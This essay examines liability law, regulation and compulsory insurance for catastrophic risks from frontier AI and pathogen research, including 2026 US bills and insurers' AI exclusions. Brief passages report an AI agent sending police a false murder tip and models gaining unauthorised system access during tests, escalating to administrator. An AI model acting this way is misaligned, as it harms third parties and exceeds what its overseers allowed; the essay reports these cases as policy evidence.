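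Courts may find that the developer was only partly responsible. For example, a bank that connects an AI agent to its payment system decides which accounts the agent can reach, and the developer may know nothing about the arrangement. If the bank could have prevented the harm more cheaply than the developer, making the developer pay gives the bank too little reason to be careful. Weil told Filan that victims should be able to sue every company in the chain whose own activity was abnormally dangerous, and that courts should hold the others liable only if they were negligent. Weil also says that AI developers can build safeguards against misuse, whereas no manufacturer can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder.

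That is less true of models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are free to download, since users can remove the safeguards. Kahn (2026) writes in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. Presumably a company that has to pay for every misuse of its model would rather run the service itself.

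Weil next argues that the negligence standard requires too little of developers. If a company runs all the standard tests before a release and a criminal then gets around its safeguards, the company has probably taken reasonable care, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Strict liability would give it a reason to wait, or to look for better methods that no court would yet require. This seems the strongest part of the case, because in a field without reliable safety methods, the most useful precautions may be ones that nobody has invented.

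Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil answers that developers would slow down only when the expected damages approached the benefits of going faster, and that society should want them to slow down then. But this holds only if developers collect most of those benefits. Suppose experiment C in the table also gave other researchers results worth £30,000. Its total value would then be £80,000, which exceeds its £60,000 cost, so it would be worth running. A strictly liable laboratory would still cancel it, because the laboratory itself would earn only £50,000.

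Weil would pay for such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes. Exempting developers from liability for the harm they cause is also a subsidy, but a poor one, because the most dangerous projects gain the most from it. This argument is right in principle, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make a similar one about research grants, but a legislature might enact the liability without the subsidies.

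Juries could also set damages too high. Weil told Filan that mistakes do little harm as long as they are not consistently in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. But juries that have heard from injured people may well set damages consistently too high when the defendant is a very rich company.

Courts also develop new rules slowly, case by case, while AI changes within months. Weil accepts this and wants legislatures to set the rules before cases arise, because expecting to pay damages is enough to change a company's decisions. That is reasonable, but it means his proposal, like regulation, has to wait for legislators to act.

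Liability for actual harm also cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages above the victim's loss, after near misses.

### Liability or regulation

Shavell's four grounds for comparing liability with regulation do not all favour the same side. Liability does better on knowledge of the danger. Weil argues that agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that they must write their rules before anyone has seen how a system fails. A jury has the details of an actual failure. However, Weil also says that no set of rules could guarantee the safety of these systems, short of a ban above some level of capability. Liability cannot guarantee it either, and a regulator who knows little can still order a company to stop.

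Regulation has the advantage over liability when the injurer could not pay for the harm. Weil told Filan that the largest insurance policies cover about $10 billion, which is enough for 1,000 deaths at $10 million a life. A developer or laboratory is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award, once those damages exceed its assets and insurance. A disaster ten times worse would then cost it nothing more. An inspector can require precautions even against disasters too large for the injurer to pay for.

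Some parties that cause harm would also never face a lawsuit. Weil describes a company that releases an open model, which helps its rivals catch up and leads a third company to rush out a dangerous product. The first company has increased the risk, but nobody could plausibly sue it. Publishing a method for making a virus more dangerous might increase risk just as indirectly.

Liability costs less to run than inspection where accidents are rare and many people do the work, because courts deal only with the accidents while inspectors must visit everyone. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so supervising them would cost little compared with the possible harm. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply that nearly 300 US laboratories work with the most tightly regulated pathogens. Supervising those would be more work, but feasible. Strict liability cases should be simpler than negligence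 cases, since the court doesn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field.

Strict liability therefore looks best for accidents that a developer or laboratory could pay for, and regulation for disasters too costly for them to cover. Shavell also concluded in 1984 that the two should often be used together. Weil does not object to some safety rules, provided the statute makes clear that following them does not protect a company from lawsuits. His disagreement with van der Merwe and colleagues is mostly about whether liability or regulation should come first.

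*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a study by the research institute RAND in which 24 US specialists assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. They were unsure whether most of the categories were desirable or feasible, and they grew more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. Mandatory audits and mandatory standards were among the least promising.

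These results offer little support for Weil, since neither of the participants' favourite options is a liability rule, and even less for those who want strict regulation. But RAND collected the answers in January and February 2025, when participants thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. Their doubts about feasibility partly reflect the politics of that time. By late 2026 members of Congress had put forward several serious bills.

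### The law at the end of 2026

The Trump administration has said that it prefers liability to new rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for "the creators" to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He has also said that the government will not be a "liability shield" for AI laboratories (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

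Existing law may not be able to do what Bessent wants. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on how careful developers must be or how courts should divide responsibility between a developer and its customers. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that there might be nobody to hold liable.

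The administration has also gone beyond liability. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and had tried to fill in visa applications. The police system marked the tip as spam and the applications were never completed, so there was almost no damage to sue over. The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded by ordering developers to report such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

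Several proposals in Congress would change who pays, though none is law:

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call this an ambitious liability regime. The draft combines it with safety standards and government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors emphasise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and they leave states free to adopt stronger protections.
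- **The CLAIM Act**, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- **A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy** would create criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A developer would be liable if it had failed to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking skills, which is close to negligence.
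- **The AI LEAD Act** treats AI systems as products. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's commentary on such legislation, describes strict liability for defective products even where the developer used "all possible care", except where someone else's substantial modification caused the harm.
- **The RISE Act** goes in the opposite direction. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes protection from some lawsuits over professional use, in return for publishing a model's instructions, test results and known failures. A developer that acted recklessly or missed a deadline for updates would lose the protection.

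Other drafts would impose a duty of care, a term from negligence law. One, the Trump America AI Act, would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would combine a duty of care with a power to override state AI laws. If enacted, the draft might block a state statute based on the Future of Life Institute's model, depending on the wording.

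AI companies have supported some liability, but on narrower terms than Weil proposes. In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, Anthropic accepted that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and that shortfall materially contributed to the harm. Weil objected that best practice might not be good enough, and noted that the letter called AI safety a "nascent field". In September 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for more government oversight, and Boak says they wanted it to address legal liability, among other matters. The Future of Life Institute says that frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass their liability on to business customers, and its model bill would make such terms unenforceable.

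The European Union has chosen product liability for AI. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove negligence in cases involving AI, but in 2025 the Commission withdrew it because member states and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree. A revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence.

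The victim must still show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. In most cases, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for frontier AI, since it would excuse the kind of unforeseen failure that Weil wants developers to pay for. The directive does not cover purely financial losses. It also applies only to products on the market or in commercial use, so it would probably not help the victims of a virus that escaped from a research laboratory or of an AI model that broke out during internal testing.

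## Why insurance is made compulsory, and whether it makes policyholders safer

Liability makes a company careful only up to the amount it could pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering whether to build a nuclear power plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in damage, but the company can't lose more than it owns. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk and spend too little on safety.

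Many laws impose an insurance mandate, a legal duty to hold a stated amount of liability cover before doing an activity. Most US states have one for car owners. A mandate gives victims a better chance of being compensated. It might also prevent accidents, because an insurer that has to pay for them has a reason to make its customers safer. Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers succeed in this.

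### What a company ignores when it cannot pay

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, describes the problem with two short expressions. Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and H the harm an accident would do. Society does best if the company chooses x to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

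x + p(x)H

A strictly liable company with assets A chooses x to minimise its own costs instead:

x + p(x) × min(A, H)

min(A, H) means the smaller of the two amounts. If the company owns more than H, the expressions are identical and strict liability works as intended. If it owns less, it behaves as though the accident would cause only A in harm.

Suppose an AI developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion, and spending an extra $5 million a year on security would halve that chance.

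| Who decides | Loss they count | Yearly saving from the security | Worth $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| Developer with $1 billion of assets, uninsured | $1 billion | $0.5 million | No |
| The same developer with $20 billion of cover, priced by risk | $20 billion | $10 million | Yes |

The last row includes only the premium, which would fall from $20 million to $10 million if the insurer charged exactly what it expects to pay in claims. The policy covers only a fifth of the harm but still changes the decision, as would any cover above $10 billion.

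Partial cover still leads to some wrong decisions. The insured developer would refuse to spend $15 million on a measure that halved the risk, although society would gain $50 million. It would also keep running a project worth $30 million a year, because the security and the premium together cost it only $15 million. The project costs society $55 million, including the remaining expected harm.

Precautions that limit the damage are a harder problem. If an emergency shutdown system reduced the loss from $100 billion to $50 billion, society would again save $50 million a year. But the insurer would pay out its full $20 billion either way, so it would have no reason to offer a discount. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reworked Shavell's 2005 model for such precautions and found that the best policy could be to ban the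 activity altogether for people who couldn't pay.

A negligence rule can lead a developer to buy security that it would not buy under strict liability. A strictly liable developer with $6 billion of assets would not buy the $5 million of security, because it would save only $3 million a year. Under negligence it would, because buying the security would free it from all liability, which is worth $6 million a year. Shavell showed in 1986, as a general result, that companies start taking proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. The case for strict liability in dangerous research is therefore weaker for organisations that could not pay for the harm they cause, unless the law also makes them insure.

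### Why the law has to require it

The companies least able to pay also have the least reason to insure. Without insurance, the developer with $1 billion of assets expects to lose $1 million a year to the disaster. A $20 billion policy would cost it $20 million a year, and $19 million of that would cover damage that the victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's 1986 model, a company that is indifferent to risk never buys such a policy, and a cautious one buys it only if its assets are large enough to be worth protecting.

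A legislature could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this is a cruder rule because it shuts out small organisations whose work is worth the risk. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage, but with such a low probability that the expected harm is only about $100,000. Requiring plant owners to have $2 million would exclude some who would willingly pay $100,000 to operate, while an insurance mandate would let those owners operate.

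In Shavell's 2005 model, the best insurance mandate does better than the best asset requirement whenever insurers can see how careful each customer is. Shavell adds that companies can often borrow against future earnings to pay a premium. When they can, he favours requiring cover for the full harm, but nobody could sell that much cover for a pandemic.

Most of the statutes he examined let a company count its own assets toward the required amount. A company as rich as Alphabet, Google's parent, could comply with a rule like that without buying a policy.

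A mandate also does little if the law does not hold the company liable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on a state report about frontier AI, makes this objection to the idea that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs.

### When insurers cannot see the precautions

Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care that comes from being insured. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how often the company inspects the plant or how well it trains the operators, the company may spend less on both. Without the policy, it would have stood to lose its own $200 million in an accident. In the 1986 model, a fully insured company takes no care if its insurer can't observe how careful it is.

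How much this matters depends on the size of the accident. A $100 billion disaster would bankrupt the developer in the table with or without $20 billion of cover, so the policy barely weakens its reason to avoid one. But a $500 million accident would cost the developer half of what it owns if it were uninsured, and only the deductible if it were insured. A mandate meant for catastrophes could therefore make companies more careless about smaller accidents. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), Gabriel Weil would avoid this by having the cover begin only once a company has used up its own assets.

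Insurers can check equipment more easily than behaviour. An insurer's engineer inspecting Pirbright could have put a camera down the drains, but would have had much more trouble predicting the staff errors at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Compulsory cover would probably do more to improve a laboratory's pipes and cabinets than to prevent such errors.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

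Insurers can counter moral hazard in several ways. They can charge riskier customers more and set deductibles, which leave customers with part of each loss. They can inspect a factory or track how someone drives. They can require particular precautions as a condition of cover, refuse to pay a customer who broke the terms, or refuse to insure someone at all. Some also fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

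The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued for relying on these tools in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They compared insurers to regulators, who also have to estimate harm and decide which safety measures are worthwhile. As Trout summarises their argument, an insurer saves money on every accident prevented after it sells a policy, even though accidents are why people buy insurance. Lower risk also allows lower premiums, which attract customers, and people who agree to safety checks tend to be the customers an insurer wants.

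American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Insurers were testing cars long before the federal safety regulator did, and they lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. This shows that insurers can pay for research that benefits everyone, although Trout calls such cooperation the exception. A study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman provides better evidence that insurers change behaviour. It examined US drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them 30% safer still.

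In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued against the view that insurance makes policyholders safer. An insurer that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a rival that can charge a lower premium because it didn't pay for the improvement. They also don't count deductibles as a success for insurance, since a deductible is the part of the loss that remains uninsured. They point to insurers that underpriced risks to win business, and to others that helped customers comply only on paper or hide information.

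Liability insurance is especially prone to that last problem, because an insurer can save money either by preventing harm or by making it harder to blame the customer. Shauhin Talesh found in 2015 that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits, and did less to improve workplaces. Trout takes this as a reason to combine insurance with strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court and so makes prevention the better investment.

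The research on pollution may be the most relevant to catastrophes. In the studies Trout collects, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, but insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced the damage. He suggests that insurers look more closely when one claim could be very large. People in the industry told him that insurers scrutinize policies above about $100 million far more than others. However, there are many storage tanks and insurers can learn from the ones that leak, while they would have no such record for engineered viruses.

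### The evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and other computer failures, is a closer comparison for AI because the technology and the attackers keep changing. It is also the sceptics' main evidence. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) applies this experience to AI, and Trout describes its findings in some detail.

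They found that insurers struggle to judge how secure a particular company is. Premiums depend mostly on facts that are easy to check, such as the company's size and industry. A company that improves its security may therefore get little or no discount, and without one the $10 million saving in the table disappears.

Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers help companies hire lawyers who keep damaging information from coming out. This protects the company from lawsuits but can make everyone else less safe, presumably because other companies can't learn from what went wrong. That would be a serious problem in fields like pathogen research and AI, where disasters are rare and small accidents provide much of the available evidence.

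Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more favourable account of the same market. It credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s. This requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password. Insurers could insist on it without measuring each customer's risk precisely, because they knew it worked and could check that a company used it. AI insurers could similarly require known defences, such as those against hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent. But nobody has yet found a precaution against the worst risks from AI that is as reliable and as easy to check.

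Trout adds that cyber insurance has generally been profitable. In 2017 two major attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, but claims for the year came to only 32.4% of premiums. The share rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes to the Covid-19 pandemic, and has since fallen back. These figures show that insurers charged enough overall, but they are little evidence of whether customers became safer. Insurers kept their losses down partly by excluding or limiting cover for catastrophic attacks.

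### Trout's case for a narrow, deep mandate

Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund his research. In a 2025 article, he tries to explain why insurers reduce harm in some industries and not in others. If companies already bore the full cost of their accidents and judged the risks correctly, insurance could only make them less careful. Insurance can help where something distorts their decisions, if insurers can correct the distortion.

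*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) put more weight on companies' inability to pay. Largely for that reason, it proposed that AI developers be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a fixed amount and be required to carry insurance. In 2025 Trout concluded, to his surprise, that inability to pay was not the main problem for the biggest developers. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, while Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. A company with $300 billion would buy the security in the table even without insurance, because it has enough assets to lose the full $100 billion.

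Trout thought that many start-ups could not pay $20 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to pay it only by raising more money. His figures are from early 2025, and the leading start-ups have grown much larger since. Shavell's model probably fits a small developer or an independent laboratory better than it fits the companies that now dominate AI.

Trout considers competition a bigger distortion. Developers believe that whoever builds the most capable AI first will gain an enormous advantage, so they fund capabilities ahead of research on rare disasters. He acknowledges that premiums alone would not change this, because a developer expecting huge profits from being first would pay the premium and keep racing. An insurer could still make every developer meet the same minimum standard, since it has no stake in which customer wins. It might also fund safety research that no developer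 wants to pay for because competitors would benefit too.

Overconfidence makes the race more dangerous because the developer that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risk, another form of the winner's curse. Trout expects insurers to be more cautious, partly because regulators make them plan for rare disasters. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, but a 1 in 1,000 disaster can fall outside that test.

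Developers could also become careless if they expect a government bailout. The government might rescue a company it considered vital to the economy, or pay for the emergency response. Private insurers could take over some of these costs. But this part of Trout's case seems weak, because he found little sign of such help after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and he notes that a disaster that turned the public against AI would make a rescue less likely.

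He compares two ways of making AI companies insure:

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small accidents | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Largely up to the insurer | None for failures of critical infrastructure, or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
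| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including one the company owns | Only financially strong outside insurers |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve little. Insurers would compete for a new market, set prices without much study, and wait to learn the real risk from claims. They would spread their attention over thousands of small policies and exclude catastrophes wherever they could. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, insurance companies they own, which would have little reason to challenge them.

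Under the narrow mandate, one bad event could cost the insurer billions, so it would have to act before claims arrived. Trout thinks the cover would probably have to come from a single specialist insurer, ideally one owned jointly by the developers, as one of the nuclear industry's insurers is owned by nuclear operators. Without competitors, the insurer could pay for safety research without being undercut, and all of its customers would benefit from the research.

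A single insurer covering the whole industry might also prefer low standards. Courts in negligence cases often compare a company's conduct with common practice in its industry, so the insurer could keep claims down by discouraging improvements that would raise the standard for everyone. Trout recognises this danger, and it is another reason for him to favour strict liability.

Cover would be expensive. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the limit a year, but would probably refuse to go much above $500 million. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. An insurer charging that would be allowing for roughly a 1 in 17 to 1 in 10 chance of paying the whole limit each year, before its own costs.

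Even so, $2 billion of cover may be too little for premiums alone to improve safety. If the annual chance of disaster really is 1 in 1,000, expected claims on the policy are $2 million a year. Halving the risk would reduce them by $1 million a year, which would not persuade a developer to spend $5 million on security. The insurer would have to require the security as a condition of cover. So any safety gain from the narrow mandate depends mainly on inspections and policy conditions, which cyber insurers have used with mixed results.

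Trout accepts that insurers may be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one, but says that a crude premium based on the scale of a company's operations would still discourage it from releasing products too fast or too widely. That seems right. Such a premium would work like the charge that made the laboratory drop its least valuable experiments under strict liability, though it would not reward the developer for running the remaining projects more safely.

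Trout's employer could gain from a law that expanded the market for AI insurance. But the company and its competitors have so far sold cover for small and medium-sized accidents involving AI products, and Trout sees little justification for mandating this cover because customers can already buy it.

### AI insurance requirements so far

Legislators have required or proposed compulsory cover for some uses of AI, but in amounts much smaller than Trout recommends and better suited to a road accident than to a catastrophe. California's vehicle code requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to show they could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, and proposed limiting compensation for death or injury to €2 million. The European Commission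 left compulsory insurance out of its proposed AI Liability Directive, which it later abandoned.

California's main law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that it caps financial penalties at $1 million and, unlike a bill the governor vetoed a year earlier, does not focus on making companies liable for harm. It therefore gives developers little new reason to buy insurance.

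Insurers have been withdrawing cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS argues that many businesses are in effect prohibited from doing what nobody will insure. That could slow ordinary companies' use of AI, but a frontier developer can carry on without cover if no law requires it. Trout says that existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure too, so a mandate that allowed the usual exclusions would make developers buy insurance that did not cover some of the worst disasters.

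## Whether insurers can price a catastrophe that has never happened

An insurer can quote a price for almost any risk if it sets the price high enough. But a premium rewards safety only if it falls when the risk falls, and for rare disasters most of the premium may have little to do with the risk.

### What a premium pays for

A premium has to cover the claims an insurer expects to pay, averaged over many years, plus the cost of inspecting customers and handling claims. It also has to give investors a return on the capital the insurer keeps for a bad year. Insurers usually charge extra in case they have underestimated the risk.

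Trout says that insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of the premiums they collect for ordinary insurance, so customers pay roughly $1.70 to $2.50 for each dollar of expected claims.

A catastrophe may require an insurer to pay an enormous sum in a single year. Suppose an AI developer buys $1 billion of cover against a disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected claims are $1 million a year. If the insurer sets aside the full $1 billion in safe investments, its investors will want a higher return than those investments earn, because they could lose everything. If they want an extra 5% a year, that adds $50 million. The premium is then $51 million before costs, or $51 for each dollar of expected claims.

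Uncertainty about the probability has a limited effect on the premium. An insurer that feared the true chance was 1 in 100 would charge $10 million to cover claims instead of $1 million, but this would raise the total premium by less than a fifth.

Insurers quoted Trout annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit, which would imply a full payout once every 10 to 17 years if the premiums covered only expected losses. If five percentage points pay for the cost of capital, the rest implies a full payout once every 20 to 100 years.

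### Whether the price still reflects the harm

The expected harm from the first $1 billion of damage is $1 million a year. If a disaster would cause no more damage than that, an annual premium of $51 million might lead a developer to abandon a project worth $30 million a year, although the project would do far more good than harm. But if the disaster would cost $100 billion, the expected harm is $100 million a year and the premium is too low. The premium would equal the expected harm of a disaster costing $51 billion, but only by coincidence, because the charge for capital depends on the size of the policy and not on how dangerous the work is.

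If the developer halved its risk, its premium would fall from $51 million to $50.5 million. A premium that covered only expected claims would fall by the same $500,000, so the charge for capital does not encourage precautions. It does discourage the work itself, and it is as large for a careful developer as for a careless one. A state that charged for expected harm would not have to add a charge for capital, since it would not need private investors.

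Insurers rarely set aside a dollar for every dollar of cover, because they do not expect all their customers to claim in the same year. If 20 developers bought the same policy and their risks were unrelated, $1 billion of capital could support all of them, because two or more would have a disaster in the same year only about once in 5,300 years.

| Yearly cost per policy | One policy | 20 policies, unrelated risks | 20 policies, one disaster hits all |
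|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Return on capital | $50 million | $2.5 million | $50 million |
| Premium before costs | $51 million | $3.5 million | $51 million |

A global reinsurer can charge even less, because the capital it holds for hurricanes and earthquakes can also support a policy on an unrelated risk. The premium for a policy of this size might then be fairly close to the expected claims.

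Frontier AI may be closer to the last column. Developers use similar methods, and thousands of businesses may depend on one model, so a single flaw could produce many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich, the head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said insurers cannot afford "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. A severe pandemic would also produce life insurance claims and reduce the value of insurers' investments while a laboratory's victims were seeking compensation.

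### Past claims and the steps to an accident

A car insurer can estimate future claims from past ones. If 10,000 similar drivers made 500 claims last year, averaging $4,000 each, the insurer needs $200 from each driver, adjusted for any changes since then. This method gives no useful answer for an event that has never happened, because an average of zero claims would suggest a premium of zero.

One way to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened is to trace the steps that would lead to it and estimate the probability of each. For example, suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply once every 10 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, the reactor will lose all power about once in 100,000 years. Engineers can learn how often each generator fails by testing it repeatedly, even if nobody has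 ever seen both fail together.

But if a flood cuts the outside supply and disables both generators once in 1,000 years, the true risk is about 100 times the calculated one, even though every number in the calculation was right. Such models can be badly wrong when the modeller leaves out a step or when two failures have a common cause. When there is little data on each step, the result also depends heavily on judgement, which is how experts on flu research reached estimates that differed by a factor of about 40 million.

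For AI, some evidence on the early steps is starting to appear. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that one model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials and changed system settings. An insurer could use such cases to estimate how often a model leaves a test environment, but it would still have to guess how often the next failure would follow. The estimate would also become outdated quickly. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) warns that AI changes so fast that past harms will often be a weak guide to the most important future ones, and that companies have no standard way of reporting harms.

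Insurers can also estimate what a hypothetical disaster would cost. The US government's terrorism insurance program asks insurers to estimate the total losses from imagined attacks, such as a cyberattack that disables several cloud-computing platforms or a bomb that destroys much of a port. An essay in AI Frontiers proposes a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. The exercise would show insurers which of their policies a disaster might affect, even if no such disaster has happened. It would not show how likely the disaster is, so it could help them set limits and capital more than it could help them reward safer developers.

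### How insurers have priced rare disasters

Nuclear power provides the best evidence that insurers can price a disaster with few past cases. American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurers that jointly cover US reactors, inspects and rates each site and can add a surcharge to the site's premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private.

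He also cites a 1981 study, which inferred from premiums that insurers were allowing for serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned study in 1975 had put it at once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

This is impressive, but a probability inferred from premiums will be too high unless the analyst first subtracts the return on capital. Damage to the core also does not always cause a public disaster, because the building around the reactor may contain it. The insurers now pass less of the risk to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence, but the maximum cover they offer has not grown substantially since 1957 after adjusting for inflation. They have been profitable for decades, but we would expect the same of an insurer that charged too little for a disaster that had not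 yet happened.

Insurers did much worse at pricing terrorism. Before September 2001, US insurers typically included it in commercial policies at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion. Many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. The danger to the airport had surely not grown 275-fold. Insurers had left the risk out of the old price, and they set the new one so high partly because they had little capital left. Companies now sell models of terrorism risk, which underwriters regard as very uncertain but better than nothing.

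Life insurers came through Covid-19 fairly well. They had long used records of past epidemics and models of how diseases spread, and European rules already made them hold capital for a pandemic. Insurers that covered business interruption took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many also believed their policies excluded pandemics, until courts ruled otherwise.

Trout concludes that insurers price "known unknowns" competently but fail with "unknown unknowns", the events they never considered. He adds that governments and other institutions were no better at foreseeing these events. The distinction is useful but easier to draw in hindsight. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001 and had paid claims for it. One part of the industry saw pandemics as an obvious risk while another ignored them. It seems to matter more whether anyone had to name the risk and price it separately.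 AI disasters and laboratory escapes are known unknowns, although their indirect effects may not be.

Cyber insurers have priced moderately large events well. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Early reports suggested that premiums did not rise much afterwards. Among the insurers that sell the largest and most complex policies, even the worst affected rarely paid out more than about 130% of their premiums in a year, and they usually recovered within two years.

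None of these events was close to the worst that insurers plan for. A 2023 estimate put the US insured loss from a once-in-250-years cyber catastrophe at $30 billion, about ten times what the NotPetya attack cost insurers in 2017. The record therefore shows that insurers can price expensive attacks adequately, but it is little evidence of whether they can do the same for a catastrophe.

### AI insurance in 2026

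Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI. A policy against software errors might cover a mistake by an AI system because nothing in it excluded one. The law firm Fenwick calls this "silent AI" and says insurers are replacing it with explicit terms, which more often exclude AI than include it. Insurers have good reason to do this before a large loss, because they have already paid claims for terrorism and lockdowns that they never meant to cover.

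AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were among the insurers that asked US regulators for permission to exclude liabilities from business use of AI, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*. Since January 2026, insurers have also had standard wording for removing generative AI from general liability policies (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). The wording comes from the Insurance Services Office, an industry body whose forms many US insurers use. By August, there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force, and no state-licensed insurer offered a product that replaced the lost cover (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

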